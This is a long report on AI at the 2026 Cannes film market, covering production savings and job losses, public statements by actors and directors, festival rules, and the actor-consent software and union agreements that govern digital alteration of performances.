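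Two deals offer some indirect evidence that large companies expect AI to be useful. Netflix agreed to pay up to $600 million for InterPositive, which was founded by Ben Affleck, Casey's brother, and makes tools that alter and tidy footage after a shoot. Netflix makes enough films to recover that sum through small savings on each, though it could be overpaying. According to *A24 Films succumbs to the AI darkside* (Bellamy, 2026), Google put $75 million into A24 to develop filmmaking tools together. That deal is weaker evidence because A24 is receiving money rather than spending it.

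Other projects have gone badly. TheWrap noted that OpenAI had closed its video app Sora, which had been due to partner with Disney, and that the video-generation company Runway had had problems at Lionsgate. It concluded that tools that help with ordinary production had so far gained more acceptance than tools meant to replace it.

Even those can put viewers off. Landymore (2026) reported in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* that in November, people at early screenings of Fincher's Netflix film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* complained of faces that changed in the middle of a scene and of fake-looking fire and traffic. Bloomberg had reported in March that Fincher was using InterPositive's software, though that doesn't establish which tools produced the images people disliked. A few angry posts are a poor guide to how a film will do, but a distributor would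 worry about them when deciding how much to offer for the next one.

### The jobs

A film without built sets or location shoots needs a smaller crew. After TheWrap's first report on *Bitcoin*, one critic accused its makers of eliminating jobs in lighting, set design and props. Hollywood was already anxious because Disney had just laid off 1,000 employees and workers expected more cuts from the planned merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery.

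The critic was partly wrong, because *Bitcoin* had a production designer, a props department and a construction team. The producers said it employed 107 cast members, 100 crew on the shoot and 54 others, numbers that TheWrap considered fairly normal for an independent film. Lighting is less clear. TheWrap's reporter saw no conventional lighting system on the set and wrote that some lighting jobs weren't relevant to the process. Kavanaugh said that the crew included gaffers, who run the lighting, and that a human technician would direct the AI.

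Kavanaugh's main reply was that without AI there would have been no film, and so no jobs on it. Nobody was going to spend $300 million on a thriller about the inventor of Bitcoin. This is a good defence of the film, but it undercuts his claim about savings. If the $300 million version would never have existed, AI neither took away its jobs nor saved $230 million. If the realistic alternative was a $100 million film with 40 locations, AI did save money, some of which would have gone to carpenters, drivers and location crews.

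The argument also doesn't apply to films that studios would have made anyway. Kavanaugh said that the cast and crew of *Bitcoin* received "full freight", the pay for a shoot of normal length, although they worked for only 20 days. That was generous, but it used up some of the savings from the short shoot. A producer with a $3 million gap to fill will be tempted to pay people only for the days they work. Kavanaugh insists that AI is "a function of cutting time" and not of cutting jobs, but there is little difference between the two for a camera assistant hired by the week.

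Much of the work on *Bitcoin* moved from the set to a computer. If all 55 AI artists worked for the whole 30 weeks, they would do 1,650 weeks of work in total, roughly four times as much as a crew of 100 would do in a four-week shoot. Liman told his Google audience that 30 Ninjas, his own AI studio, had hired unemployed film editors, and screenwriters who now generate shots. Kevin Reilly, a former television executive who runs the AI company Kartel, told TheWrap that work in entertainment tends to shift rather than disappear, but admitted that retraining isn't "an easy pill to swallow". An AI studio may well have a job for an unemployed editor, but it is less clear what it would offer a driver in Antigua.

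Not every AI film will need as many artists as *Bitcoin* did. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction film in which generative AI produced every image, opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December. About 31 people made it, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). The two films are very different, but the comparison suggests that the number of jobs depends on how much of a film its makers still want to shoot.

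Kavanaugh expects cheaper production to lead to more films and therefore more work overall. If budgets halved and financiers kept spending the same total, they could pay for twice as many films. But every extra film would need a distributor and an audience, and Pollard and others were already struggling to find distributors for the films they had.

### AI as an analyst

Dealmakers spoke more freely about AI whose output does not appear on screen. Follows writes that at Cannes in 2025 AI seemed to be everywhere and nobody knew what to do with it. A year later, people were happy to say that they used it to analyse projects, draw storyboards and suggest marketing copy, and panel speakers promised that AI agents would give producers an "unfair advantage". More than a dozen people pitched him start-ups that would turn a script into a storyboard or do other preparatory work. But he found that it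 was still "unsayable in polite company" to present AI as the creator of a film.

One use he mentions is the simulated focus group. In a normal test screening, a studio shows a film to a few hundred people and asks what they thought. In a simulated one, a producer might give a language model the script and have it respond as different kinds of viewer, such as a teenage horror fan or a parent of small children. This costs very little, and the producer can do it before shooting, when changing the ending only requires rewriting a few pages. Audience profiling is meant to estimate which people would watch a film based on the other films they like. A sales agent could use it to show a German distributor that a thriller appeals to people who saw two recent hits.

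The office tools do more routine work. Scheduling software can group an actor's scenes together so that the production pays her for fewer days. Alan Pao of NewHollywood.com is testing a screenwriting tool on his own script, and told TheWrap that it mostly gives him feedback on what he has written.

These uses cause less offence than a generated actor, and few viewers would notice them. They can still take work away from people, and those dozen start-ups threaten storyboard artists as much as Acme threatens set builders. The savings are probably much smaller than those Kavanaugh claims, because a production spends far more on its shoot than on storyboards and marketing copy. Nervous distributors, though, may value these uses more for reassurance than for savings.

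It is unclear how much reassurance a simulated audience should provide, because a language model can produce a plausible opinion from a teenage horror fan without predicting how many teenagers will buy tickets. The model has also learned from what people wrote about earlier films, so it may rate scripts more highly when they resemble those films. Follows thought that the market had already lost its appetite for discovery and was working from a narrow checklist. A producer who revises every script to raise its score from the same model could narrow that checklist further.

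## What actors and directors said in public

Actors and directors disagreed about AI when they were asked about it on camera. Semafor called AI the starkest divide of an otherwise subdued festival. Headlines also changed some of their remarks, most of all Demi Moore's.

### Demi Moore's answer

Moore spoke at the jury's press conference on 12 May, the festival's opening day. A Variety reporter asked how AI was affecting the film business and whether it needed more regulation. Shafer and Donnelly report in *Demi Moore Says Hollywood Must ‘Find Ways’ to Work With AI* that she called it a big question and said that "against-ness breeds against-ness". She said that AI was here, so fighting it meant fighting "a battle that we will lose", and that finding ways to work with it was "a more valuable path to take".

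She said she didn't know whether the industry was doing enough to protect itself, but that her inclination "would be to say probably not". She added that AI had beautiful aspects and that there was nothing to fear, because true art comes from the soul, which nobody can recreate "through something that is technical".

Taken as a whole, Moore's answer is closer to a call for the industry to accept AI and protect itself at the same time, though the line about the losing battle sounds like advice to give up when quoted alone. Halliwell's report for Reuters included both points in its opening sentence. In the summary on the Festival de Cannes website, Moore says that fighting AI "totally" is "probably a lost cause", which is milder than her actual words. The summary also omits her doubts about protection.

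TheWrap's *Demi Moore Thinks Hollywood Must Find Ways to Work With AI* (2026) made a different mistake by printing Moore's remark that "if we start censoring ourselves" we shut down creativity straight after her doubts about protection, as though she regarded limits on AI as censorship. She had made the remark earlier in the press conference, in reply to a question about politics.

Moore didn't explain why the industry needs protection if it has nothing to fear. She may have meant that AI can't replace art but can still hurt the people who make it. For example, a producer can replace a dubbing actor with soulless software if they think viewers won't mind. AFP's report in Prothom Alo described mounting job losses among dubbing artists and translators.

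Paul Laverty, a fellow juror who writes films for the director Ken Loach, spoke after Moore and raised the question of ownership. He said that the technology investor Peter Thiel "doesn't care a toss about equality", and objected to "tech-bro billionaires" dictating how people live. He also complained about the effect of data centres on water supplies, and wanted people to demand that AI be "more transparent and democratic". The two jurors were less opposed than No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* suggested. Moore had just said that the industry probably wasn't protecting itself, and Laverty, who was much more specific about whom it needed protection from, didn't claim that anyone could stop AI.

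### Jackson, Gray and Aronofsky

Peter Jackson, the director of *The Lord of the Rings*, received an honorary Palme d'Or at the opening ceremony. The next day, 13 May, he said of AI, "I don't dislike it at all. To me, it's just a special effect." According to DW's *Cannes moments*, he expected some people to make great movies with it and others to make films that "will be crap".

Jackson co-founded the visual effects company Wētā FX, so he was comparing AI to something he knows well and has benefited from. The comparison works for what appears on screen, since a viewer may not care whether an artist modelled a troll by hand or generated it. But it doesn't address the complaint about training, because an artist can model a troll without first feeding thousands of other people's films into a computer.

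Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) pointed out that the directors James Cameron and George Miller had made similar comparisons, and that veterans like them have less to fear from job losses than most people in the business. They may still be right about special effects, but their relative security makes them poor spokesmen for junior effects artists.

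James Gray was in Cannes with *Paper Tiger*, a family drama in the main competition. In an Associated Press interview that Newsday carried, he said AI could be "a very helpful tool" in some cases. He didn't think it would come close to "the only true infinite we know, which is the soul" in our lifetimes, or even our children's. He recommended that young people study the humanities and read Tolstoy.

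Gray and Moore were both relaxed about AI, partly because they believe it can't do the most important part of the work. That belief is partly faith and partly a prediction, so someone who shared their values but expected the tools to get much better could be worried.

Darren Aronofsky spoke on Saturday 16 May at a symposium, evidently the market's AI for Talent Summit. TheWrap reported that he dismissed the threat of AI replacing him. "The reality is, storytelling is my art," he said, adding that "it may even be easier to tell stories". He had the clearest stake of the directors who welcomed AI, because his studio, Primordial Soup, has been releasing *On This Day… 1776*, a series of entirely AI-made short films about the American Revolution, which divided the creative community. As a director, he can also keep telling stories with a smaller crew, but the crew members he no longer needs may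 be less reassured.

### Craft and bad writing

Guillermo del Toro returned to Cannes on the opening day for a screening of the restored *Pan's Labyrinth*, his 2006 fantasy set in Franco's Spain. TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026) quotes him as calling the film "more pertinent than ever", because people now insist that resistance is useless and that "art can be done with a fucking app". He told the audience never to give in to fear. He didn't name Moore, who spoke on the same day, and resistance is the film's subject, so his remarks may not have been a reply to her. In 2025, he had said that he would "rather die" than use generative AI.

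Del Toro gave a fuller explanation in July at San Diego Comic-Con, where he announced that the restored film would return to cinemas in October. Euronews (2026) reported that he had converted it to 3D by hand, with "absolutely no goddamn AI". "It's not about who gets the job," he said. "We are protecting a lineage of art." He worried that if a generation never learns its craft, the history of the medium will stop there.

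A better contract or a properly licensed model wouldn't answer this objection, which also applies to uses of AI that caused little offence at the market. Images from storyboard software may never appear on screen, but drawing storyboards is one way young artists learn to tell a story in pictures. Still, cinema has survived the loss of film crafts before. Few editors today learn to cut film with a blade, and del Toro would need to show why losing skills to AI would be worse.

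TheWrap quoted Seth Rogen in its report on the mood at Cannes, though it didn't say where he was speaking. "I don't understand what it's supposed to do," he said of AI. He said that whenever he saw an Instagram video announcing that Hollywood was "cooked", what followed was "the most stupid dog shit I've ever seen in my life". He added that anyone whose instinct is to use AI and skip the process "shouldn't be a writer", because that person isn't writing.

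Better software could overcome Rogen's first objection, and video generators have been improving quickly. His second would remain, because even a brilliant generated script would not have been written by its supposed author. But that objection doesn't apply to every writing tool. Alan Pao's mostly comments on his own pages, so he still goes through the process of writing.

Five German directors presented rules for their own filmmaking at Cannes, in a revival of Dogma, the 1995 movement led by the Danish director Lars von Trier, whose members made films under strict limits. Screen Daily described the revival as a counter-movement to AI. One of the five, Ilker Catak, is researching his film without the internet. Another is Tom Tykwer, whose film *The Light* is on Flawless's list for visual dubbing. Tykwer's choices may be consistent, because a director can keep computers out of one film and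 let a distributor use them to sell another.

### The French actors' letter

Commentators at Cannes kept mentioning an open letter from about 4,000 French actors, including Bérénice Bejo, Léa Drucker and Swann Arlaud. Adami, which manages performers' rights in France, supported the letter and announced it on 23 February, three days before the César awards, France's equivalent of the Oscars. Adami's *IA : 4000 comédiennes et comédiens tirent la sonnette d'alarme* (2026) gives the text.

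The signatories called AI extraordinarily valuable for some trades but a "devouring hydra" for performers. In one case they cited, an actor was offered €250 to let AI use his image in a commercial for a large French company, in place of two days of filming. They also said that people were cloning actors' voices without permission, and that some of these cases had led to formal complaints.

The people cloning voices didn't ask permission, while whoever was making the commercial asked but offered only €250. According to the letter, hundreds of less established performers sign away their rights for AI because they often can't afford to refuse. A law requiring permission would address the voice cloning, but it wouldn't prevent such low offers unless it also set a minimum payment or gave actors a way to bargain collectively.

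The signatories called for urgent, "ambitious" regulation so that AI could coexist with artists' work and respect copyright and performers' rights. They didn't ask for a ban, despite the hydra comparison. They were much angrier than Moore, but seem to have shared her doubts about existing protection.

Actors in the English-speaking world had their own campaign, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which accuses technology companies of building AI on creative work without permission. Its 800 supporters include Cate Blanchett, who attended the festival, and Scarlett Johansson, according to *Films will need AI labels, warns Cannes boss* (McTaggart, 2026). Johansson stars in *Paper Tiger*, whose director had taken a rather different public position on AI.

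### Steven Soderbergh's Lennon documentary

Soderbergh had his own work to defend as well as his opinion, because he had brought a film made partly with generative AI. *John Lennon: The Last Interview* uses a conversation that Lennon and Yoko Ono had with a San Francisco radio crew on 8 December 1980, hours before Lennon's murder. The recording lasts two hours and 45 minutes, and the documentary lasts 97 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta’s AI in his Lennon documentary*.

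Soderbergh was determined to let the recording play, so he needed images to accompany it. Photographs and archive footage would cover most of the film, but not the passages where the couple became philosophical. He put off that problem as long as he could. Then, as he told the Associated Press in *Steven Soderbergh uses AI in documentary about John Lennon at Cannes* (2026), "we just started playing and ran out of time and money". Meta, which also became the festival's sponsor, offered him its AI tools and help finishing the film.

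The AI images fill about 10% of the documentary. PetaPixel's *Steven Soderbergh Confirms Use of AI Images* (2026) quotes an interview in which Soderbergh described them as "little pockets" adding up to ten minutes. He had asked for circles of light, and for a black rose that turns into something like a Busby Berkeley dance number and then into a red rose. Other images show babies, paints being mixed, and a caveman winking by a fire.

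The Associated Press reported that the film contains no deepfakes of Lennon. But AFP wrote before the premiere that Soderbergh had obtained AI-generated video of Lennon and Ono, and Follows also described the footage that way. An AI-generated Lennon would have had invented gestures and expressions that Lennon could no longer agree to. An AI-generated rose doesn't raise this problem of consent, although the question of what Meta trained its software on remains.

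Soderbergh said he used AI so openly partly because someone with "a certain amount of creative credibility" needed to test how audiences would react. "How do you know where the line is until somebody crosses it?" he asked, though he didn't think he had crossed it himself. He also called himself "my own whistle blower". He argued that people elsewhere were using AI to manipulate the public without saying so, and that he owed his audience a full account of his methods.

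He also said that AI has to be necessary, meaning that it should be the only way, or truly the best way, to achieve what he wants to see. His own film may not meet that standard. With more time and money, he could have hired an animator to draw a black rose. Meta's tools may have been the only solution he could afford, which is a good reason for a producer to use them but doesn't by itself satisfy his rule. He did find the software artistically useful in one way, because it quickly gave him something to respond to when he struggled to describe what he wanted.

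Critics at Cannes "overwhelmingly slammed" the AI sequences, the Associated Press reported. Its own writer found them "fairly banal" and not very different from special effects. Opinion of the rest of the film was kinder. TheWrap wrote in *John Lennon* (2026) that the film would have been notable however Soderbergh had made it, because of its intimate view of Lennon's state of mind. The Film Verdict was less impressed, and in its own *John Lennon* called the film a polished memorial that lacked new insights and had "no pressing reason to exist" beyond making money from Beatles nostalgia.

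The reviews are an imperfect test of the images, because the uproar had started months earlier, when Soderbergh first revealed he was using AI. Some critics probably arrived expecting to hate those ten minutes. But Soderbergh is a respected director who used AI sparingly and disclosed it fully, and he still couldn't win them over, so less famous directors can't expect an easier time.

Soderbergh's Lennon documentary still had no American distributor when it premiered, according to Particle's *Soderbergh’s Lennon Documentary Debuts at Cannes to Praise and Pushback Over AI*. In Festival de Cannes' *Thierry Frémaux reflects on the 79th edition in an interview with Variety* (2026), the festival's director listed the film among the "experiments" that had rewarded people who looked beyond the competition.

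### The festival's rules on AI

Frémaux shared both Jackson's calm about AI and the French actors' worries. In March, he told Keslassy (2026), in *Cannes Chief Thierry Frémaux on Hollywood Cutbacks, Festival Politics and Industry Upheaval*, that AI would "become normalized and integrated just like other technologies before it". He also said there that it could be another form of piracy, and that writers and actors were right to worry about its misuse. On 11 May, he promised to stand with artists, raised the idea of a "made without AI" label, and joked that he had heard James Cameron used special effects in *Avatar*. He wanted legislation, and warned of "a big risk that things will turn into a lie" on screen.

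Reports conflict on whether the festival itself bans AI films. McTaggart wrote that it had banned the technology from the competition for the Palme d'Or, because AI "imitates very well but it will never feel deep emotions". Bream described a wider ban in *Cannes Festival Lineup*. After watching the online announcement of the films on 9 April, she reported that Cannes would show only "human-created" work.

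Both accounts probably go back to Iris Knobloch's speech that day, in which she refused to let AI dictate to cinema. Brăteanu, in *The Cannes Film Festival will not allow artificial intelligence to influence cinematography*, reports that she also said AI can imitate but will never feel. This is a statement of principle, and Brăteanu mentions no accompanying rule. Screen Daily (2026) covered the same event without reporting a ban. The Associated Press wrote that Cannes, though strict about clothing on the red carpet, was issuing no decrees against AI films "for now".

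The festival's published rules support the Associated Press's account. Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations Official Selection feature films* (2025) has 14 articles, and none mentions AI. A film must be recent, must not have appeared online or at another international festival and, if it is in competition, must open in French cinemas. Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations Short Films In Competition* (2025) and *La Cinef*, which sets the rules for film-school entries, have no AI clause either.

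Entrants must also accept separate "preselection conditions", which could contain other rules. But a ban on AI there would be hard to reconcile with what Frémaux said on 11 May about a film made entirely with AI. He said nobody had submitted it, but if they had, "we would have watched the film", and the answer might have been no or maybe. Bream's broader version can't be right in any case, since Soderbergh's documentary was in the Official Selection. That documentary had a special screening outside the competition, so it doesn't show whether an AI film could compete for the Palme d'Or.

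The regulations give the festival "sole discretion" over what it shows, so Frémaux and his colleagues don't need a ban to keep out an AI film. They can turn it down without giving a reason, as they do with more than 2,000 other films every year.

The festival has less freedom once it has chosen a film. If an illustrator complained that a selected film contained AI images copied from her work, then under its rules the festival couldn't judge the complaint, and wouldn't withdraw the film on those grounds without an enforceable French court decision. The festival lasts 12 days, so the film would almost certainly screen before any such decision.

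Actors might argue that a producer who changes their performance without asking has violated a clause requiring filmmakers to respect "the integrity and dignity of all the film's contributors". But the clause also covers health and safety, and the festival probably had conduct on set in mind.

Earlier in May, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced that it would consider only performances "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" for Oscar acting nominations. It added that AI tools in general would neither help nor harm a film's chances. Cannes also gives prizes for best actor and best actress, but its regulations don't require the winner to be human.

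## What consent software guarantees an actor

According to TheWrap, the tools that Scott Mann promoted at Cannes would help actors and filmmakers "guarantee" that no technology used their likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) without their agreement. The wording was the reporter's, and Mann may never have promised that much, but his company, Flawless, comes close. The company's *Assistive AI for Film & TV* says that its consent software, A.R.T., ensures that "the actor reviews and consents to every change before release". Flawless makes a weaker claim on the page for DeepEditor, its editing tool, where it says performers "can review and approve" every change made with AI. That wording does not ensure that they will get the chance to do so.

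According to the manual Flawless publishes for A.R.T., asking the actor is one of several ways to clear an altered shot for use, and the production chooses among them.

### How a request works

Flawless' manual, *The Artistic Rights Treasury (A.R.T.)*, exists in at least two versions, which differ on drafts. An earlier version exempted draft-quality shots from review and noted that draft downloads always carried a watermark. The newer version has just two levels of quality, draft and final, and review is on by default for both. Its latest dated screenshot is from October 2025, so Flawless may have changed some details since then, particularly after it announced its wider platform in May 2026.

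In the newer version, an editor first creates a project and labels it either "Editing" or "Localization". For an editing project, she chooses a rights clearance manager, the person on the production side who decides whether to ask an actor for consent. Flawless' *A.R.T. for Requesters* suggests a production coordinator or post producer for this role. But whoever creates the project can take the role herself, so the person who wants a change may also decide whether the actor hears about it.

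The editor then alters a shot. Flawless calls the result a "vub", short for visual dub, even if the shot stays in the same language. Every vub starts with a watermark, which makes it unusable in a finished film. To get a clean copy, the editor sends the manager a request, and Flawless' *Downloading Your Vub* warns that the editor can't withdraw this request.

The manager receives an email and fills in a form. If he decides to consult the actor, he enters an email address for the actor or a representative, such as an agent. Flawless' *A.R.T. for Rights Holders* describes how the actor then follows a link, enters a one-time code, watches the altered performance and chooses "Approve" or "Decline", with an optional note. The code confirms that the reviewer can open that inbox, but the production still has to enter the right address.

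If the actor approves, the editor can download the clean copy. A.R.T. adds the decision to a ledger, which also records changes to the project's consent settings.

The software is a decent system for a production that wants to ask permission. Without it, somebody would have to email clips to agents, chase the replies and keep a record of them, and a busy producer might not bother. The default settings also favour the actor, because in an editing project the manager has to make a decision before anyone can get a clean copy, unless someone has turned review off.

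### Ways around the actor

The manager has several options besides asking the actor. Flawless' *A.R.T. for Rights Clearance Managers* describes them:

| What the manager does | Does the actor get a request? | Can the editor get a clean copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Records that the shot needs no consent | No | Yes |
| Records that the production already has consent | No | Yes |
| Sends the shot to the actor | Yes | If the actor approves |
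| Denies the request himself | No | No |
| Overrides the actor's refusal | Yes, before the override | Yes |
| Switches off review for drafts, final shots or both | No | Yes, for new exports |

Flawless's example of a shot that needs no consent is a draft that the production wants for a screening but not as the version it shows the actor. An audience could therefore see an altered performance before the actor does. According to the manual, a manager should switch review off if the production handles consent outside DeepEditor, as a studio with its own legal department might.

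A project labelled "Localization" skips A.R.T. The label is for productions that already have a dubbing agreement, or broad consent from the actors to change their faces. Flawless describes no step at which anyone has to produce that agreement, and writes that it trusts customers "to act in good faith". An editor could apparently break the rules and avoid the process by mislabelling a project, without the software stopping her.

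The consent override is the hardest option to reconcile with Flawless's advertising. The instructions begin "In case you need to bypass consent", and following them gives the editor a file to download immediately. Flawless repeats them in its guide for editors but doesn't explain whether an editor who isn't also a manager can follow them.

Some reasons for an override are innocent. An agent might press "Decline" by mistake, or an actor might refuse and later change her mind by telephone. The manual doesn't limit overrides to such cases, but it says the ledger will record them.

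Flawless also has a good reason for letting some shots through without asking anyone, since the actors' union allows producers to make some changes without consent. SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the studios, set out in its *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), requires a producer to get an actor's consent before digitally altering a recorded performance, unless the performance "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The agreement also exempts a long list of changes made after the shoot, including timing, continuity, costume and "an adjustment in dialogue". SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that the exceptions exist so that producers can "fix it in post".

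Two of the exemptions cover the work Flawless is best known for. Under the 2023 terms, a producer can alter a performance without consent to get a less restrictive rating, as with the changes to *Playdate*, or to match an actor's lips to a foreign language. Another exemption covers changes needed to sell a film in a particular market. The agreement gives the example of replacing dialogue about a plane crash in the version shown on planes. A production that uses A.R.T. to ask actors to approve such shots may not need their permission.

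Mann made a similar point to Walden in *Going Deep*, an article for film editors. He said if a change isn't substantial, or uses something the actor has already recorded, it "falls under pre-consent" according to the union. "Pre-consent" is a generous term for changes the actors haven't agreed to in advance, which producers can make without asking them because the union has agreed to that.

Flawless describes A.R.T. most accurately on its help page *Ethical Data and Artistic Rights*, where it says the software lets productions notify artists and lets artists accept or reject changes. The software gives a willing producer a convenient way to ask for consent and keep proof of it. Mann may reasonably feel that a software company can't do much more, since a studio is unlikely to buy a tool that gives actors a veto their contracts don't.

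### One altered word

Suppose the producer of the $10 million thriller has raised the last $3 million and shot the film. A supporting actor plays the killer's husband, who tells a detective, "I was asleep when she came home." A test audience finds the ending dull, so the producer decides to make the husband an accomplice who knew all along. Her editor replaces "asleep" with "awake," taken from another scene, and uses DeepEditor to change the actor's mouth to match.

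In the best case, the manager sends the actor playing the husband the shot that makes his character more sinister. He watches it and approves, and the producer has a dated record of his consent. Most actors get less than this when an editor changes their work by ordinary means. But his approval covers only that shot. If the producer also rewrites the detective's reply to make the husband look guiltier, A.R.T. has a procedure for consulting the actor who plays the detective, but none for consulting the actor who plays the husband. Editors have always been able to change a character by cutting the lines around him.

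If the manager selects "We already have consent" because the actor signed a contract, the actor gets no email and the editor gets her clean copy. Whether he consented depends on the contract, which the manager doesn't have to upload to A.R.T., as far as the manual describes.

If the film is under a SAG-AFTRA contract, consent to an alteration must be clear and conspicuous, with a "reasonably specific" description of the change, and the actor must sign or initial it separately. A contract signed before the shoot could hardly describe a change that the producer thought of after a test screening. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) says that fine print allowing a producer to use a member's "simulated likeness and voice" isn't valid consent to a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or appearance.

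The producer could also argue that she never needed consent, because swapping one word is "an adjustment in dialogue". The actor could reply that the swap turned his character into a criminal, so the performance is no longer substantially as he gave it. The 2023 text puts no limit on the size of an adjustment, so he might lose. Under Flawless's guidance, a performance "distinctly changed" from what was scripted or recorded has probably changed substantially, which favours him, but that guidance isn't part of his contract.

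An actor without a union contract may be worse off. SAG-AFTRA says many of the non-union AI contracts it has seen grant permanent, irrevocable rights to a person's likeness or voice, usually without letting the person approve individual uses. If the husband had signed such a contract with the producer, the manager could truthfully record that the production had consent.

In the third case, the manager asks and the actor declines. He took the part because the husband was a decent man. The project shows the request as "Rejected". In an older edition of Flawless' *A.R.T. for Requesters*, the editor's next step is to change the shot and submit a new request, which would at least give the two sides something to negotiate about. But the manager can select "Override", and the altered shot goes into the film.

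The actor might not find out until the premiere that his refusal was overridden. Flawless's guide for actors describes a page where they can see outstanding, approved and denied requests, but doesn't mention any notice of an override. The ledger is kept in the project, on the production's side of the software. If the actor learns of the override, the ledger could be excellent evidence that the producer asked, was refused and went ahead, but he or his union would first have to obtain it.

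He could then bring a claim under the union agreement. If the producer has no exemption, an arbitrator could award him money, but the 2023 agreement allows no other remedy, so the arbitrator couldn't order her to change the word back. Flawless compares A.R.T. to clearing a song or archive footage, but the husband has less bargaining power than a songwriter. A producer who can't get permission for a song usually has to leave it out, because its owner could ask a court to stop her distributing the film.

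Flawless could improve the actor's position fairly cheaply by having A.R.T. email him a copy of the ledger entry whenever a manager overrides his refusal or claims that he has already consented. The producer could still rely on her contract, but she would have to do so openly.

The fourth case takes place outside the production. Once the trailer is online, a stranger copies the actor's face and voice and uses another company's AI model to make a video of him recommending a fraudulent investment. A.R.T. is not involved, because the stranger has no DeepEditor project and no rights clearance manager to send a request, and no ledger records that none was sent.

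Flawless's plan to bring other companies' tools into A.R.T. might help with productions that use those tools through its platform. It won't help with people who don't intend to ask for consent, like the strangers the French actors said were cloning their voices. Taken literally, the guarantee TheWrap described would have to protect actors from these people too, and no editing company could do that.

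### The 2026 union agreement

The union contract protects actors in American films more than any software does, because a producer can't disable its terms after signing it. SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new agreement with the studios in 2026, with 91.4% of votes in favour, according to Screen Daily (2026). The agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

One change could help the husband directly. Under the old terms, a producer might have written "awake" into a new draft after the shoot, then claimed that the altered line was "as scripted". The Association of Talent Agents' *Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) says that "scripted" now refers only to a script the performer received on or before the last day he performed the scene. The summary mentions no change to the separate exemption for adjusting dialogue, however, so the producer can probably still try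 to rely on that.

For films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027, the agreement also requires producers to get an actor's consent before using a digital replica to dub the actor's performance into another language. Until now, they could do this without asking. The change could matter a great deal to Flawless, whose first product was for dubbing, but a company that alters only the mouth in real footage might argue that it hasn't made a digital replica. If the rule does apply, productions that label their projects "Localization" will need to make sure their actors have agreed.

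Studios can now build a replica from footage of the film itself, without scanning the actor, and the agreement confirms that such a replica has the same protections as one made from a scan. Producers must restrict access to replicas and take reasonable steps to prevent theft. If they sell a replica to another company, they generally remain responsible for how the buyer treats the actor, unless the union has approved the buyer and the buyer has accepted the same obligations in writing. A producer who uses a replica made by someone else must pay the actor at least the union's daily rate. The producer must also pay residuals, the further payments actors receive when a film is shown again or sold, if a live performance would have earned them.

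None of this would stop a producer from replacing the husband with an AI-generated character. The union calls such a character a "synthetic" if it looks human but doesn't resemble any identifiable actor. Consent rules do little to prevent this because there is no actor whose consent is needed. The studios have instead agreed not to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides didn't define the phrase. But a producer has to show that the synthetic offers more than a digital replica of a real actor would, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this narrows its use considerably.

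A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain with it, and the union can go to arbitration. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month. He told TheWrap that companies' uncertainty about the outcome is "itself a deterrent". He may be right, because damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned in the role, and a month's delay is expensive for a production that has already booked its stages. The union had been expected to ask instead for a simpler payment into a fund, equal to the wages a human would have received. People in Hollywood called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, and studio sources said it was a non-starter.

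Actors have even less protection when a studio licenses its films to an AI company. If the studio is paid for the licence and the films will help train a generative system for public use, the studio must notify the union and, if the union asks, meet to discuss it. The agents' summary lists no right for the actors to refuse. A studio could legally license the husband's performance to train the kind of model that a stranger later uses to imitate him.

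The agreement binds only the producers who have signed it, not a stranger who copies an actor without consent. Many of the films for sale at Cannes come from countries with different unions and contracts, or from producers with no such agreement.

### A registry and a bill

Two other projects are aimed more directly at the stranger, or at the company whose model he uses. The first is the Human Consent Standard, launched on 12 May 2026, the day the festival opened, by RSL Media, a non-profit co-founded by Cate Blanchett. *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), by the law firm Venable, describes the standard.

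Consent software lets a person tell AI companies whether they may use her creative works, her identity (including her face, voice and movement), any characters she owns, and trademarks. She marks each one "allowed", "allowed with terms" or "prohibited". RSL Media planned to open a free public registry in June 2026, which AI systems could check before they took in or generated protected material.

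If the husband had marked his face and voice "prohibited", a company that checked the registry could refuse the stranger's request before making the video. This is an advantage over A.R.T., which covers only productions that use it. The registry would also reach people without agents or lawyers. But the standard is voluntary, and Venable points out that it gives a person no new right to sue a company that ignores it. An actor might still use his entry as evidence in a case under existing law, since the company could hardly say that it had no way of knowing his wishes.

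At least five competing schemes already exist for telling AI companies what they may use, so a company could plausibly say it was following a different one. RSL Media also hadn't specified how the registry would deal with jointly owned work, or with characters that belong to a studio. An actor can register his own face, but the studio may disagree about how the character he plays can be used.

The second project is the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress that would give everyone a federal right over their voice and visual likeness. No such federal right exists, and state laws vary widely. The bill would prohibit digital replicas made without permission. It would also require online platforms to take them down after a complaint, and protect platforms that comply from being sued.

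The bill has had unusually broad support. When it was introduced in the Senate in July 2024, its backers included the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, and OpenAI, according to SAG-AFTRA. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026. As of June 2026, Congress had not passed it.

Such a law would give the husband a clear basis to demand that a platform remove the investment video. It might also strengthen the registry, because a court could treat a company's failure to check it as evidence that the company knowingly ignored his rights. Removal after a complaint would be much better than nothing, but the husband would have to find the video first, and by then some people might have lost their savings. Finding the stranger would be even harder, especially if he lived in another country.

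### Consent and bargaining power

All these measures depend on actors being able to say no, and many can't afford to. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), SAG-AFTRA asks whether a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't consent to a digital replica, and replies, "The short answer is yes." The union argues that producers were already making scans a condition of employment, only less openly, and that actors now at least find out in advance and can decide whether they want the job on those terms.

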